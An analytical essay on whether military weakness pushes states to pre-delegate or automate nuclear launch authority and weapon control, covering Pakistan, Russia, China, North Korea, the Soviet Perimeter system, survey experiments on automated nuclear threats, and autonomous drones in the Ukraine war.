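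No Indian brigades crossed the border, so the war never tested whether Pakistan would send its tactical weapons forward or let officers fire them. Nasr may have helped keep the brigades out, or India may have preferred air strikes anyway. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, and the defence minister then said none had taken place. This fits the argument by the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, that nuclear pressure between the two countries often consists of alarming talk without any change in the alert status of their forces.

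In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army rocket force armed with conventional missiles. The force gives Pakistan a way to answer limited strikes without using its nuclear weapons, and suggests that a weaker state can also respond to danger by fixing its original weakness.

### Russia changes places with NATO

In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It gave up little by doing so, because it and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO. War plans later found in East German records included early nuclear strikes, so the promise may not have been sincere. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia's army decayed and NATO became stronger in conventional forces. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. It also kept far more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, between 1,000 and 2,000 by American estimates.

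NATO relied on tactical nuclear weapons when it felt weaker and gave up most of them once it was stronger, while Russia moved towards relying on them. Because the same two sides exchanged positions, a difference in national character can't easily explain both changes.

Experts disagree about how early Russia would use such weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that Russia might fire a few early in a war it was losing to frighten its enemy into stopping, a strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate". Sceptics replied that no published Russian doctrine set such a low threshold, and that Russia had spent heavily on conventional missiles to depend less on nuclear ones. Russia's 2010 doctrine allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only if the war threatened the state's existence. A revision in November 2024 widened this to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territory of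 Russia or Belarus.

Russia's conduct in the war in Ukraine has not settled the argument over when it would use nuclear weapons. In 2022 Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history", as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* recounts, and he put his strategic forces on "special combat readiness". But Russia used no nuclear weapons when its troops retreated that autumn, or when Ukrainian forces occupied part of its Kursk region in 2024. Either its threshold is higher than some feared, or neither defeat was serious enough to reach it.

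Russia has also stopped before the fifth step, as far as outsiders can tell. It reportedly keeps its tactical warheads in central storage, away from the units that would fire them. A state can therefore rely on the threat of early nuclear use without giving up control of the weapons, at least in peacetime.

### Weaker powers that held back

China is the most important exception. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, although the United States and the Soviet Union were vastly stronger. It kept a small arsenal for decades and stored the warheads apart from the missiles. China did not change its pledge even after border clashes with Soviet troops in 1969. In the 1980s Chinese scientists developed a neutron bomb, a weapon well suited to stopping Soviet tanks, but China appears never to have deployed it.

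India did not copy Nasr. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, attributes this to a belief that nuclear weapons are useful only for threatening retaliation. If a few of its weapons are sure to survive an attack and destroy cities in return, a country does not need to match every new type its enemy builds.

India's behaviour towards China is a better test than its restraint towards Pakistan, because India's army is larger than Pakistan's but India is weaker than China. Sethi notes that neither India nor China made nuclear threats during their tense military standoff in 2020. India does have short-range missiles that could in principle carry small warheads. South Asian Voices mentions Prahaar, which has a range of up to 150 kilometres, as a possible battlefield weapon. China no longer keeps its arsenal small and has raised the readiness of some of its forces,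 so the restraint of both countries may partly have ended.

| Weaker conventional side | Stronger rival | Threat of first use | What outsiders know about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, late 1950s | Soviet Union | Yes | Senior American commanders had advance authority |
| Pakistan since 1998 | India | Yes | Officially central, but some analysts expect delegation in war |
| Russia since 1993 | NATO | Yes | Apparently central, with tactical warheads in storage |
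| China, 1964 to about 2020 | Soviet Union and United States | No | Central, with warheads apart from missiles |
| India since 1998 | China | No | Central, under civilian leaders |

Of these five, only the United States is known to have pre-delegated the use of nuclear weapons, and it had the strongest nuclear arsenal in the world. That may partly reflect what governments have published. The American instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s, and the Pentagon took nearly two more decades to release the details.

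### Why Pakistan differs from China and India

In his later book, *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, Narang tries to explain why smaller nuclear powers choose different postures. A state with a reliable protector uses its weapons mainly to draw that protector into a crisis. One without a protector that faces a stronger army next door chooses asymmetric escalation. If it faces no such threat, the choice depends on whether political leaders trust their armed forces. Leaders who do can delegate control of the weapons and choose asymmetric escalation, while those who don't keep control and rely on retaliation.

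The political scientist Andrew Coe disputes the last part in McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015), *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*. He argues that early nuclear use is valuable only to a state that would otherwise lose on the battlefield, so the outside threat is enough to explain the choice. His simpler theory makes the same predictions as Narang's except for Israel after 1991, which Coe's gets right, and France after 1991, which Narang's gets right. The book studies only six countries, so these two cases do little to settle which theory is better.

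China is hard for both theories to explain. After its split with Moscow, it had no reliable protector, and the Soviet army was just across the border. China fits the theories only if that army did not count as a severe threat, presumably because no invader could hope to occupy so large a country.

China's geography makes it less vulnerable to invasion than Pakistan. China could give up a lot of land and keep fighting, but Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city, is less than 30 kilometres from the border, and a 50-kilometre Indian advance there would be a national disaster. The Himalayas also make a sudden armoured invasion between China and India very difficult, which gives both governments more time to respond.

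Pakistan moved to a readier nuclear posture when it faced the prospect of a faster defeat. According to Khan, it at first planned for a relaxed posture because India's slow mobilisation would give it warning and leave time for diplomacy. It turned to readier forces after the 2001–2002 standoff and the emergence of Cold Start. Pakistan's army had been weaker than India's all along, so weakness alone does not explain the change.

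Analysts disagree about Pakistan's aims. Sethi, an Indian analyst, argues that Pakistan needs the threat of first use because it supports militant groups that attack India and wants to keep India from retaliating. Narang also thinks the posture has allowed Pakistan to challenge the territorial status quo more aggressively. Khan presents it as a defence against a larger neighbour. A state that wants only to be left alone can often rely on threatening to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but one that expects to provoke its rival, or believes its rival is looking for an excuse to invade, needs a threat that deters smaller attacks too.

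Relations between politicians and soldiers probably also make pre-delegation more likely in Pakistan than in India or China. Pakistan's army has dominated nuclear policy since 1977, so pre-delegation would mean generals trusting their own officers. India's civilian leaders and China's Communist Party have kept nuclear weapons under political control. Because Pakistan also has the worst geography and the least time to react, we can't tell from its case how much the army's influence matters by itself.

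### Officers and machines

These cases provide little direct evidence about states and firms that lag in AI, because neither NATO nor Pakistan was clearly behind in nuclear weapons. According to Sethi, India and Pakistan each had about 170 warheads in 2024.

Delegating to an officer also differs from delegating to a machine. Eisenhower sent a senior official to make sure his commanders understood the "letter and spirit" of their orders, and each commander could still doubt a report, wait for more information or refuse to fire. Software would apply its rules even in a situation its designers had not foreseen, and the same fault could affect every weapon that used it. But engineers can test software in thousands of simulated attacks, while nobody can find out in advance how a general will behave after losing contact with the capital.

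Automation might reduce the need to delegate. In 2012 Pakistan announced a "fully automated" command system to give its leaders a continuous picture of their forces. If such a system survives the start of a war, leaders have less reason to let officers fire on their own. But Khan reports that Pakistan is far behind India in space and information technology. This lag could make pre-delegation more tempting, because an enemy can more easily break a command network that depends on older equipment and has little satellite support.

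Yet the same lag rules out some dangerous options. Khan thinks Pakistan and India are unlikely to adopt launch on warning, partly because their command systems cannot yet guarantee timely and accurate information. Better sensors would remove that obstacle, but a missile would still take only a few minutes to cross the border.

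## Vulnerable nuclear arsenals, launch on warning and automatic retaliation

A government with many nuclear missiles may still doubt that it could retaliate, because a surprise attack might destroy the missiles or kill everyone with the authority to launch them. Horowitz and colleagues argue that such a government can find risky automation attractive, because an accident seems less dangerous than losing the ability to retaliate.

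A government with a vulnerable nuclear arsenal could automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that stay at sea or in the air for long periods, let software choose more of the targets, or automate the launch itself. Horowitz restated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* as a tendency, other things being equal. He expects the type of government, the state of the technology and beliefs about accidents to matter too.

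Suppose, for illustration, that a country's chance of being attacked in a crisis is 10 per cent multiplied by the chance that its retaliation would fail. If retaliation would fail 5 per cent of the time for country A and 60 per cent of the time for country B, their risks of attack are 0.5 per cent and 6 per cent. Assume also that automatic retaliation would remove this risk but add a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, and that a mistaken launch is as bad as being attacked. Automation would then raise A's overall risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent and cut B's from 6 to 1 per cent.

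If B's sensors were so poor that the chance of a mistaken launch was 8 per cent, automation would make B less safe too. Technical backwardness can therefore discourage an insecure country from automating, if its officials know how bad their equipment is. The example also assumes that the rival knows about the automatic system. If it doesn't, B's risk of attack stays at 6 per cent and automation adds the risk of a mistaken launch.

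### How a rival's AI could cause the fear

Smaller nuclear powers protect their missiles mainly by hiding them, on trucks that move around the country or in submarines. AI might help a rival find them. Drones could watch large areas for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to track a launcher almost in real time.

38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) proposes that South Korea link satellites, other intelligence and swarms of drones into a "kill web". Its software would automatically recognise North Korean missile launchers, leaving almost no delay between spotting one and firing at it. North Korea has an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, so losing even a few dozen would matter a great deal to it.

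A country could place sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to report passing submarines. Software could also work out where to search. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme that aimed to collect ocean data and train algorithms to track better than people can.

A lag in military AI could also create a nuclear danger even if AI does not help the rival find any missiles. If the rival's army uses AI to plan and strike much faster, the lagging country's leaders may fear that they will lose the war, or die, before they can think properly about using nuclear weapons. Launch on warning and pre-delegation would then look more attractive. Horowitz doubts that the effect would be large, because nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional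 and nuclear forces share command systems, since a conventional attack could cut the links to the nuclear weapons.

### Why tracking may prove harder than it sounds

After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to hit it. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within almost 7 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 140 square kilometres. The attacker would need to track the launcher continuously and use a weapon that can change course in flight.

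The attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher at once. If the defender has 20 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones are small, have little power, and can't easily send messages through water. Horowitz thinks that even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

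He accepts that faster progress than experts expected would increase the danger. To show how uncertain forecasts are, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected algorithms to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, which they were doing within ten. But better software doesn't shorten a missile's flight or carry a radio signal through seawater, so the physical obstacles may last longer than the forecasts about algorithms did.

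A government may still fear that a rival can track its launchers before the rival is able to. It can't know what the rival's intelligence agencies can do, and it could lose its whole arsenal if it wrongly trusts its hiding places. According to the second-strike argument, its leaders would then start to automate because they believe their launchers can be tracked, even if most of them are safe.

### Petrov and the trouble with alarms

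Launch on warning saves missiles from destruction, but the government must rely on its sensors because no explosion has confirmed the attack yet. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes less.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest confidence rating that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and recalled "a funny feeling in my gut". He correctly reported a malfunction.

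Petrov could not launch missiles himself. A different report from him would have given Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide whether to launch, but it would not by itself have started a war. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the display's design made his job harder. The satellites had detected flashes of light, and if the screen had shown the word "flash", it would have reminded him that somebody still had to interpret them.

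His doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, about 91 per cent of alarms are real. Leaders who wrongly believe they are in such a crisis will therefore think a false alarm is very likely to be real. This makes the governments most afraid of a surprise attack the most likely to believe a false alarm, and they also have the strongest motive to launch on warning.

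Software can feed this fear. During the Cold War, the Soviet leadership had the KGB, its intelligence service, develop a computer program called VRYAN. It compared the strength of the two sides and was meant to show leaders when they had to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' existing beliefs, so the program's results confirmed the leaders' fears. In late 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that the NATO exercise Able Archer was the start of an attack.

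A machine-learning system trained on simulated attacks could repeat the mistake. Horowitz and colleagues think it could at best alert officers to unusual activity. A country preparing to attack may also look much like one preparing to respond to an attack.

The side with better computers had these problems too. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American commanders' live warning screens as a large Soviet attack. The United States has still kept the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, even though its submarines give it one of the most secure second-strike capabilities in the world. This seems to conflict with the theory that states adopt launch on warning because their arsenals are vulnerable. A likely explanation is that the land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, so they are vulnerable even if the arsenal as a whole is not.

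### China's move towards launch on warning

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues attributed Chinese officials' fear of missing an attack to weak early-warning systems and improvements in American weapons that can strike quickly. They reported that China was investing heavily in AI that would help its forces recognise a disarming attack and respond faster. They also worried that Chinese officials, who often described AI as decisive in war, might trust AI's advice too much.

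Since 2021, the Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces have described a shift from a policy of retaliating only after an attack to one of launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". China has built warning satellites and radars, along with at least 300 new missile silos. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

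China's shift toward launch on warning fits the second-strike argument in that China worried about a disarming attack, but the timing fits less well. Its arsenal was far more vulnerable in the 1970s and 1980s, when it had few missiles and nothing like today's warning network, and it couldn't launch on warning then. Fear of a disarming attack may have been the motive all along, but China became able to act on it only as it grew richer and technically stronger.

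The new silos may also explain part of the change. A missile in a silo is easier to find than one on a truck, so China has more reason to fire it early. China can launch faster without handing the decision to a machine. Outsiders know much more about China's satellites and silos than about the software that advises its leaders.

### Perimeter and what it automated

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic retaliation than any other country is known to have gone. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a response if an American strike killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have described it differently in interviews, but most accounts agree on these steps:

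1. In a crisis, someone in authority switched the system on.
2. A network of sensors looked for the light, radiation, tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found one, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
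5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Steps 2 to 4 required no human action, but leaders had to turn the system on, and officers in the bunker made the final decision. Perimeter affected human control most by bypassing the chain of command and leaving that decision to a few junior officers with very little information.

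Perimeter also had a slower trigger than launch on warning. It waited for explosions on the ground, so a satellite error like the one Petrov saw could not have set it off. That fits the former officers' account that it was meant to relieve the pressure on leaders. But an accidental explosion at a Soviet base during a communications failure could have brought the bunker officers much closer to launching.

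Some former officials said the Soviet Union had studied or developed a system for automatic retaliation but never deployed it, while others said it was active. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says it may still operate in some form. If most accounts are right, the system is the best example in support of the second-strike argument, because the Soviet government accepted less control from the top to be sure of retaliating. However, the Soviet Union had enough missiles and feared instead for its leaders and communications.

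### Similar ideas in the United States

The United States automated some of the same tasks. In 1968 its Strategic Air Command began using a computer network to send launch messages to forces in the field. A person had to start the process, but the network could then deliver the order even if an attack destroyed the command centres. The main difference was that Perimeter could transfer the authority to launch because its sensors had detected an explosion and nobody had answered.

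Lowther and McGiffin called for an American "dead hand" in 2019 because they thought American command was becoming vulnerable. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond before an attack crippled the command system. People in the leading AI power could evidently make the same argument as people in an insecure one, and for the same reason.

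The American government chose otherwise. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. While developing the B-21 bomber, the air force also decided against flying it without a crew on nuclear missions. General Robin Rand, who led the bomber force, said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop". Officers' wish to control their own weapons probably mattered as much here as confidence that America could retaliate after a nuclear attack, though the effects of the two are hard to separate.

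### Poseidon

Russia has been more willing to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin described in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle carrying "massive nuclear ordnance". In theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it successfully.

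Poseidon is one of a group of weapons that Russia designed to get around American missile defences. If those defences worked well enough, they could stop the few Russian missiles that survived a first strike, so Russia wants a way to retaliate that the defences can't block. Its fear of losing its second-strike capability has little to do with AI.

A weapon can be uncrewed without deciding by itself to attack. A ballistic missile, for example, has no crew once it leaves its silo. But a missile flies for half an hour, while the Poseidon torpedo could be on its own for weeks or longer, with no one on board to notice a fault or question an order. Staying under water would make it hard for an enemy to find, but also hard for Moscow to recall, because messages travel poorly there.

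Horowitz notes that such weapons could also make a country feel safer. A state with only a few submarines has to bring them home regularly, but an uncrewed craft could stay out for months, giving the state a more reliable second strike. He still expects most countries to avoid these weapons for fear of losing control, though he calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

### North Korea's automatic response

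In September 2022 North Korea passed a law stating that if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that this clause was new, and that the law repeated that Kim Jong Un alone decides on nuclear use. Experts quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* saw it as a response to the threat of a "decapitation" strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. South Korea openly plans for such strikes and for destroying missile launchers before they fire.

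The word "automatically" in North Korea's law probably refers to people carrying out orders prepared in advance, rather than to a machine. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a recorded or programmed order that Kim would give his commanders when he feared an imminent attack. The order would name the weapons, launch sites and targets. The law also mentions a command organisation, appointed by Kim, that assists him from the decision to the launch. No public evidence shows that North Korea has sensors and software like Perimeter's.

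Kim had other ways to ensure retaliation, but each would have reduced his power. He could have named a successor with authority over the weapons, who might have become a rival. He could have let officers decide, but he has replaced his senior commanders unusually often, which suggests that he doesn't trust them. An order prepared in advance lets him keep control of the decision. It also leaves the whole system dependent on him, which gives an enemy who thinks the order might never get out a reason to target him. In a crisis, Kim would have to either use the order too early or risk being killed before he could use it.

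A revised constitution, which South Korea published in May 2026, moves in another direction. Under Article 89, command of the nuclear forces belongs to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the nuclear command organisation. Analysts disagree about how much this changes:

- **A new policy:** The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats it as North Korea's first mention of delegation. It suggests that Kim wants scattered missile units to be able to fire after losing contact with him.
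- **An old plan made public:** 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) thinks it most likely that such plans had existed for years.
- **More power for Kim:** Han Ki Bum, a former deputy head of South Korean intelligence, told DW that the amendment enshrined Kim's exclusive right to use nuclear weapons.

Article 89 only permits delegation, and the clause about an automatic strike dates from 2022. Some newspapers nonetheless presented the change as a new automatic rule, as in The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026).

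North Korea is the clearest current example of a government that fears losing its ability to launch a second strike and has responded by preparing to launch faster. It is also far behind its enemies in almost every military technology. But it has announced only a prepared order and the possible delegation of authority to officials, and neither needs software to make a decision. If South Korea built the AI-driven "kill web" that some of its strategists want, Kim would have more reason to automate, but he would still have to trust whoever wrote and ran the program.

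### Promises of human control

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz described the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons as informal. They recommended a legally binding agreement that would include more nuclear powers and that each country would write into its own law. Unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, Russia has not promised to maintain human control.

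China's part in this agreement is some evidence against the second-strike argument, because China worried about missing an attack and still promised to keep people in charge. But the promise may not have constrained China much, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can still automate its early warning, its analysis of an enemy's intentions or its search for enemy missiles. Under the agreement, a president who has six minutes to judge a computer's alarm still counts as being in control.

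Horowitz expects the least secure countries to be the least willing to sign such agreements, as they have the most to gain from automatic retaliation. If he is right, the agreements will mainly bind the states that were least likely to automate anyway. They could still be useful if they made a secure country's rivals less afraid of it.

### Automation as a threat

So far the purpose of automation has been to survive an attack. A government might also automate to frighten its opponents, even if its missiles were perfectly safe. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that a government can make such a threat more believable by visibly giving up its freedom to back down.

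His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Governments can also make "a threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers share a rope, one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge of the cliff, without intending to jump.

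Automation could have the same effect. Suppose a country values defending an ally at 10 and would lose 100 in a nuclear strike. It should intervene only if the chance of a strike is below 10 per cent. If it believes the enemy's leader would probably not dare to order a strike, it may put the chance at 5 per cent and intervene. If it believes a computer will fire regardless, it may put the chance at 15 per cent and stay out. The enemy has then deterred the intervention without firing anything, but it runs the risk that its computer will make a mistake.

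Horowitz and colleagues suggest that this might appeal to a risk-tolerant state facing a rival with stronger conventional forces. Schwartz and Horowitz add that it might also appeal to a government that is losing a war and has little left to lose, which is another case of gambling for resurrection. In both cases, the motive is military weakness rather than a lag in AI.

An automatic retaliation system cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists. Horowitz and colleagues compare a hidden system to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer swerve, but the oncoming driver doesn't know it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so the system could not deter American leaders, although it could calm Soviet leaders.

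Announcing a system doesn't solve the problem either, since a government has good reason to bluff and get the benefit of the threat without the danger of an accident. It is also unlikely to publish its program to prove that the system is real, because an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a leader who has publicly staked his reputation on it, who is desperate, or who is known to distrust his own officers. They also argue that an opponent who is only partly convinced may still be careful.

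### Testing the threat on voters and politicians

To find out whether such a threat would work, Schwartz and Horowitz presented people in Britain with a hypothetical crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, AI systems will launch automatically as soon as Russia's sensors detect NATO's attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the threat.

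The researchers ran the experiment three times. In Study 1, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Study 2, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Its wording was softer, leaving out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect. In Study 3, in October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

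| What people were asked | Study 1, public | Study 2, public | Study 3, MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Should Britain join the attack? | Less support | No significant difference | About 9 points less support |
| How likely is Russia to use one by mistake? | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

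In Study 1, the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent, but 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it whichever threat they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to backfire by increasing support for higher military spending and opposition to nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on either, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was already alarming.

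Puzzlingly, MPs were less willing to fight under the automated threat, even though they thought nuclear use about equally likely under both threats. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports average estimates of 39.1 per cent under the automated threat and 38.5 per cent under the non-automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can reason with it, or that they thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and the 9-point difference in willingness to fight amounts to only about ten people.

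How much automation adds depends on the measure. The MPs also read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with this warning, the automated nuclear threat raised opposition to fighting by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. About a third of that increase came from automation, and the rest came from making the nuclear threat explicit. When the researchers counted how many MPs supported fighting at all, automation accounted for about two thirds of a 13-point fall. A government that wanted to deter British politicians might get much of the effect with an explicit nuclear threat, without the danger of an automatic launch.

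Participants in the experiments also read that the system was real and switched on. In an actual crisis, the hardest part would be working out whether Russia was bluffing. All the participants were potential targets of the threat, so their answers bear on whether automation would benefit the state making the threat, but not on whether the leaders of a weak state would build such a system, knowing that they too would lose the power to stop it.

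Schwartz and Horowitz think nuclear powers can best protect themselves from such threats by making their own second-strike capabilities more secure. A state that no longer feared decapitation would have less need of a dead hand for defence. But it could still want one to win a confrontation over a place like Estonia, where its army might lose even though its missiles were safe.

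## Autonomous weapons in armies short of soldiers and technology

Drones have been tested in combat, while the nuclear evidence consists mostly of plans, laws and threats, because no country has ever fought a war with an automatic nuclear launch system. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find or follow a target without a pilot's help, and each has reason to feel weak. Ukraine is short of soldiers, while Russia is behind in AI and depends on foreign chips. Their war is therefore a good place to look for evidence on whether weakness leads armies to let weapons operate without human control.

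### Jamming and the lost link

A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. The link is most likely to fail just before impact, when the drone is low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal and close to any jammer protecting the target. Software can take over for this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone uses its camera to follow it even if the radio link fails.

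CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The figures will vary with the weather, the target and jamming, but even half this improvement would matter to an army that loses drones every day.

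When software completes an attack, the pilot loses the last chance to call it off. Suppose a pilot has marked a target in each of 1,000 attacks, and in 2 per cent of them would notice a mistake on the final approach, such as a civilian car that looked like a military one. If the radio link lasts to the end in 200 attacks, the pilot stops 4 of them and hits 196 correct targets. If software completes 750 attacks, it hits 735 correct targets and 15 wrong ones. The army hits 539 more correct targets with software, but also makes 15 mistakes that the pilot would have avoided.

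The 2 per cent figure is invented, but any army under heavy jamming faces this kind of trade-off. An army that is losing ground will probably accept the mistakes, especially if the people harmed are not its own.

A drone can also withstand jamming without autonomy if it trails a thin optical cable that carries the pilot's commands until impact. In Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, the entrepreneur Ragnar Sass writes that such drones are immune to jamming and can strike up to 30 kilometres from the front line. But each drone still needs a pilot, so the cable does not help an army that is running out of people.

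### One operator, several machines

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukraine's frontline units often have 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they are supposed to have, and some have only 30 per cent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts estimate that the whole army is 300,000 people short. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery now do much of the work that infantry used to do.

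Better guidance eases the shortage of pilots as well as the problem of jamming. At a 15 per cent success rate, a pilot has to fly about 20 missions to hit three targets, while at 75 per cent four are enough. The next step is to give each pilot more machines. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, that has one operator control a whole bombing raid to save manpower.

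Assigning several drones to one operator can weaken human control even if no rule changes. An operator who divides attention equally among five drones watches each for 12 seconds a minute. If two of them request permission to attack at the same moment, the operator has to approve one of the attacks in a hurry or let the target go. The operator is still officially "in the loop", but can give each approval less attention than someone watching a single drone.

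The larger army in a war can also run short of soldiers and want machines to replace them. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes Ukraine as running out of soldiers, and Russia's recruitment as getting worse relative to its losses. Russia has a much bigger population, but it loses many more people by attacking than a defender would.

### What software does and what people decide

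By September 2026, both armies in the Ukraine war were using AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide drones to them, according to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026). The table outlines how software and people usually divide the work.

| Task | What the software can do | What a person usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keep the drone on course when satellite signals fail | Chooses the route or the search area |
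| Recognition | Mark likely targets on the screen | Decides whether to attack one |
| Final approach | Follow the chosen target until impact | May be unable to call off the attack if the link fails |
| Selection and attack together | Reportedly, choose a target and strike it | Chooses the area and launches the drone |

Recognition software already affects what operators notice. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko (2026), of Radio Svoboda, that the AI could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it before he had noticed it. He was still free to decide, but the square showed him where to look. If the software fails to detect a civilian nearby, a tired operator may miss the civilian too.

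Sources disagree about how far full autonomy has progressed. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years but not yet a reality. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen people and found no weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* quotes Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, as saying that his country had partly put such autonomy into some devices.

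UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten quadcopters, programmed before launch, attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024 with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. Operators who later flew other drones over the area reported that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His statements are the only public evidence that drones have killed soldiers in this way, and he works in the industry that builds them.

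Even in that attack, people chose the place and time. But they could not tell a soldier who was fighting from one who was trying to surrender, and nobody could call the drones back.

Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the last stages of an interception. The country has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so its restraint depends on rules that the ministry could change quickly. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 that keeping a human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument" because the operator is under pressure to defer to the machine. His warning about automation bias is sound, but he goes too far, since an operator who rejects even a few bad targets saves lives.

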